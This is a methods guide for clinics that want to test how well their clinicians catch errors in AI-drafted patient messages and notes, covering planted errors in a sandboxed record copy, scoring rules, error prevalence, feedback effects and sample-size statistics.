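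## How to test reviewers in one clinic

Published detection rates come from other people reviewing other drafts, so a clinic that wants to know how well its own clinicians check AI text has to test them. It can build the test from methods that researchers have already tried on prescribing, chart review and mammograms:

1. Take a sample of the clinic's own AI drafts and correct every mistake in them.
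2. Choose errors of several types, graded by severity.
3. Plant them in some of the drafts, inside a copy of the record system, and leave the other drafts clean.
4. Have clinicians review all the drafts at their usual pace.
5. Compare the final texts with the planted errors and score each error as corrected or not.

The closest model is a Mayo Clinic simulation, described in *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors* (Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues, 2020). Eight clinicians who treat children with cancer and blood disorders ordered drugs for fictitious patients. The five scenarios contained ten safety risks, and the clinicians caught an average of 5.5. Because they were ordering drugs, the score is weak evidence of how well clinicians catch errors in AI drafts, but a clinic could copy much of the procedure.

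### Real drafts or staged visits

Drafts from the clinic's own software have the style and mistakes that its reviewers see, but they also contain private information. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Johns Hopkins for trying out AI on patient messages, inside the institution's firewall and separate from the live record. The software masks names, dates and other identifiers, but it missed four in a check, so the team treats every real message as private even after masking. It also masked some drug names by mistake, which could hide a planted error in a review test. People who tried the system asked for more information about each patient, and a clinic's reviewers would need the chart too.

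Reviewers are easiest to test on patient messages, because they can read the patient's own words. Visit notes are harder, because a clinician who wasn't at the visit can't remember what the patient said, and providing a transcript makes the task easier than it is in many clinics. Raka and colleagues suggest that trainees see a simulated patient with the AI scribe running and then review a note with planted errors. This tests memory as well as reading, but it takes far longer. At the average of 4.5 minutes per edit that O'Kane and colleagues cite, one clinician could review 20 ready-made drafts in an hour and a half. Adding a 15-minute staged visit before each draft would increase the total to about six and a half hours.

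### Which errors to plant

The best errors to plant are ones the software has already made. The test needs some error-free drafts, so someone has to check a sample of drafts against their sources and correct them. That person can list the mistakes they find and copy them into other drafts.

The severity scale that Taylor and colleagues used at the University of California, Davis, is a useful guide. A heart tracing recorded as a heart ultrasound got a 2 out of 5. A wrong dose in the plan and a note that left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue each got a 4. But the Davis physicians graded by their own judgement, and a clinic needs grades that two people would agree on. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, agreement between two AI models on the severity of the same details was only 0.18 without written criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement. With criteria, agreement between a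 different pair of models was 0.66, and an outside clinician who applied the criteria to other findings gave the same grade in 9 of 12 cases.

The more categories of error a clinic tests, the fewer errors it can plant in each. A clinic with little time should probably plant only serious errors, half of them wrong statements and half omissions, with no more than one in each draft.

### Why the test needs a copy of the record

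Planted errors must never enter a real patient's record or inbox. If reviewers catch one error in three, as in the patient-message study, they will send or sign two of every three planted overdoses. Catching these afterwards isn't a safe plan, because a patient can act on a message within minutes, another doctor may rely on the note, and software may repeat the mistake in the next summary. The patient also hasn't agreed to be part of the test.

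Wyatt and colleagues used the "Playground" version of Mayo's record system, which looks and works like the live one but has invented patients and doesn't send orders anywhere. They duplicated the test patient so that several people could work at once, and the records reset every night. *The Impact of Electronic Health Record–Based Simulation During Intern Boot Camp* describes a similar copy of Epic that keeps each user's own settings. That team also moves the dates in each case forward to the day of the test. This kind of setup mainly requires staff time to build the cases. Before anyone starts, IT staff should confirm that the copy can't send messages or prescriptions outside the test system.

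### How common to make the errors, and what to tell reviewers

One drawback of using a copy of the record is that reviewers know they are being tested. An experiment with mammograms gives some idea of how much this could matter. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had consented, and none reported recognising a test case. They missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, they missed 12%.

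The clinic and the laboratory differed in two ways. About 1% of cases in the clinic had cancer, compared with 50% in the laboratory, and the radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient was waiting. The study can't separate the effects of these differences, but *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory search task in which only the frequency of targets changed. People missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such increase, possibly because its task was fairly easy. On balance, a test full of errors will probably overstate how well reviewers catch them in practice.

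Making planted errors as rare as real ones takes a lot of reviewing time, though. With one faulty draft in 100, a clinician would spend seven and a half hours reviewing for every planted error. With one in five, it would take about 23 minutes. That rate seems a reasonable compromise if the clinic treats the result as optimistic.

Evans and colleagues could use the live queue because the images had invented identities and the team blocked them from official interpretation. A fictitious patient's message in a live clinic inbox is riskier because a nurse might book an appointment or a doctor might order a drug.

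A clinic can ask staff to consent to a test of how people review AI drafts without describing the errors or saying how many there are. Staff may resent a secret test if they discover it, but they will search harder than usual if they know that errors have been planted. At Mayo, participants didn't know the scenarios beforehand, and routine tasks with no hidden risk kept attention off the ones that had one. Participation was voluntary, and eight of the ten clinicians invited took part. Those who decline a voluntary test may be the ones who check least, but it would be harder to convince staff that a compulsory test isn't an inspection.

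### Pace, scoring and feedback

Reviewers should review about as many drafts in a sitting as they do on a normal day, with their usual interruptions. The Mayo sessions took place in offices or a conference room in the clinic, and pagers and phones often interrupted them. But a colleague watched, which probably made people more careful, so it would be better to have the software record the final text instead. A fixed time limit makes clinicians easier to compare, but it also partly determines the score.

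The scorers need rules written in advance. If the draft gives 80 units of insulin instead of 8, changing it to 8 is a correction, but changing it to 18 is not. A reviewer who discards the draft and writes a safe reply has also removed the error. A reviewer who adds "please check the dose" has noticed something but left the wrong number in, so this counts as a miss, though a clinic may want to record it separately. Two people should score the texts without knowing which reviewer produced them.

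Reviewers should get feedback only after everyone has finished, because it changes how people perform. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014), in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, gave 116 trainee doctors ten minutes with a simulated intensive care chart that contained 14 safety issues. The trainees recognised about 39% of the issues. The researchers then showed each trainee what they had missed, and 25 of them later took a second, equally difficult case. The average for those 25 rose from about 40% to 63%.

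That is encouraging for training, but it also means that feedback from one test can affect a clinician's results on the next. A clinic that tests its staff, buys a tool with source links and tests the same staff again can't tell whether the tool or the first test helped. Giving the tool to a random half of the reviewers would avoid this problem. Raka and colleagues also suggest having trainees rate their confidence in a review before they see their score. This takes almost no effort, and trainees may be surprised by how the two compare.

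### Three rates to calculate

detection rate = planted errors corrected ÷ planted errors

false-alarm rate = clean drafts with a needless correction ÷ clean drafts

residual rate = share of ordinary drafts with an error × miss rate

The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate. A needless correction changes something that was right, so a warmer greeting doesn't count.

Suppose 20 clinicians each review 20 drafts, four of which contain an error. That gives 80 chances to catch an error and 320 reviews of clean drafts. If the clinicians correct 28 of the errors and make needless corrections in 16 of the clean reviews, the detection rate is 35% and the false-alarm rate is 5%.

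Calculating the residual rate also requires the share of ordinary drafts that contain an error. That share has to come from an audit, not from the share of drafts in which the clinic planted errors. If 4% of ordinary drafts contain a serious error, the residual rate is 4% × 65%, or 26 drafts in 1,000. This calculation assumes one serious error per faulty draft and leaves out any new errors that reviewers introduce.

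The audit can be larger than the test itself. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose a local audit for AI that helps with diagnosis. They note that if 1% of cases involve serious harm, a site needs about 1,000 cases to expect ten such cases. If 5% of drafts have a serious error, a clinic would need 200 drafts to expect ten with such an error.

### How uncertain a small test is

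In the message study, five to seven of the 20 physicians caught each error. The Wilson interval, a standard way to put a range around a percentage from a small sample, shows how little 20 people can establish. With p for the share caught and n for the number of chances, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For five out of 20, this comes to 0.29 ± 0.18.

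| Errors caught | Detection rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| 7 of 20 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 51% to 100% |

The last row shows why a clinic should not rank individual reviewers by their scores. A doctor who catches all four errors in a test might still miss almost half of all errors in the long run.

Amoei and colleagues advise setting the acceptable limit before the audit and treating the audit as too small if the confidence interval includes that limit. A clinic that wanted its reviewers to catch at least half of serious errors couldn't tell whether catching seven out of 20 was a failure, because the interval runs up to 57%. It would have to test more or restrict where it uses the drafts.

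### Many drafts, few clinicians

The Wilson formula treats every chance to catch an error as independent, but one clinician's results tend to be similar. Someone who skims will keep missing errors, so the fortieth draft they review adds less information than the first draft reviewed by someone new.

Statisticians measure this with the intracluster correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clusters, which here are clinicians. It is 0 if all clinicians are equally good and 1 if each catches either everything or nothing. With m faulty drafts per clinician, the test needs more drafts by a factor of:

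1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Nobody seems to have published an ICC for catching errors in AI drafts. *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations* (Singh, Liddy and colleagues, 2015) gives ICCs for 84 primary care practices in Ontario. The median was 0.088 for yes-or-no measures of care, such as whether a patient had a cholesterol test. ICCs were usually higher where the data came from one physician rather than several, so 0.088 may be too low for a test of individual reviewers.

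The Mayo scores allow a rough check. If all eight clinicians had been equally likely to catch each risk, chance alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 1.6. The actual standard deviation was 2.1, which corresponds to an ICC of about 0.09. The match is reassuring, but with only eight people, the extra spread could be due to chance.

With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.088, splitting 200 faulty drafts between five clinicians gives only about as much information as 45 independent drafts. Splitting them between 50 clinicians raises that to 158.

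Suppose a clinic wants to estimate its detection rate to within ten percentage points. If it has no idea what rate to expect, it should plan for 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest. It would then need 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1², or 96 independent chances to catch an error. If each clinician reviews ten faulty drafts, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.088 = 1.79, so the clinic needs 172 faulty drafts and therefore 18 clinicians.

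| Faulty drafts per clinician | Clinicians needed if ICC is 0.088 | Clinicians needed if ICC is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31 | 39 |
| 10 | 18 | 27 |
| 20 | 13 | 24 |

Testing more clinicians with fewer drafts each also takes less clinician time in total. If one draft in five is faulty and each draft takes 4.5 minutes to review, 31 clinicians with four faulty drafts each need about 47 hours, compared with about 68 hours for 18 clinicians with ten each.

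Few clinics have 31 clinicians to test. A small practice can avoid part of the problem if it tests all its reviewers and wants to know only about them, because it doesn't have to guess how other people would have done. Eight doctors reviewing 12 faulty drafts each would give the 96 chances to catch an error. But results also cluster by error. If all eight doctors see the same 12 errors, the result depends heavily on those 12, so the clinic should prepare more than 12 errors and give each doctor a different selection.

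### A rough estimate of what gets through

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the residual rate, the share of signed notes that still contain a serious error. The Davis physicians found a serious error in 5.3% of their scribe's notes, and physicians in the message study missed 65% to 75% of errors. Multiplying these rates suggests a residual rate of 34 to 40 per 1,000 signed notes.

This figure isn't reliable enough to quote as the rate for AI scribes, because it combines a rate from notes with a miss rate from replies to invented patients. Doctors may be better or worse at checking notes on their own visits. Both samples were also small. The 5.3% is 19 of 356 notes, with an interval of roughly 3% to 8% even before allowing for clustering.

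A more basic problem is that the 5.3% counts only errors that the physicians noticed. If they noticed two-thirds of the serious errors, another 27 or so notes per 1,000 contained one they missed. If they noticed only 25% to 35%, as in the message study, about 100 to 160 more notes per 1,000 did. The count also depends on how an error is defined, as Fox and colleagues showed in the scribe census by reviewing the same possible errors under different standards. A clinic should therefore use its own error and miss rates, both for the same kind of draft and with the same written definition of a serious error.

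### Signs of a misleading test

Without some error-free drafts in the test, a clinic can't count false alarms, and reviewers may realize after a few drafts that every one contains an error.

If everyone catches nearly everything, the errors may have been too obvious. *Room of errors simulation for improving patient safety knowledge* describes eight teams of nursing students who searched a mock hospital room for staged hazards. The teams found 77% of the hazards overall. Some hazards were found by all eight teams, but only one team noticed that the sheets were soiled. Choosing different hazards could have produced almost any score. A clinic should check how often reviewers caught each error, and be suspicious of a high average that comes mostly from misspelt names and impossible dates.

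Counting any edit as a correction overstates how many errors reviewers catch, but it is tempting because software can do it automatically. In the message study, 11 to 13 of the 20 physicians edited each faulty draft. Counting those edits as corrections would have given a detection rate of 55% to 65%, about twice the share who fixed the error.
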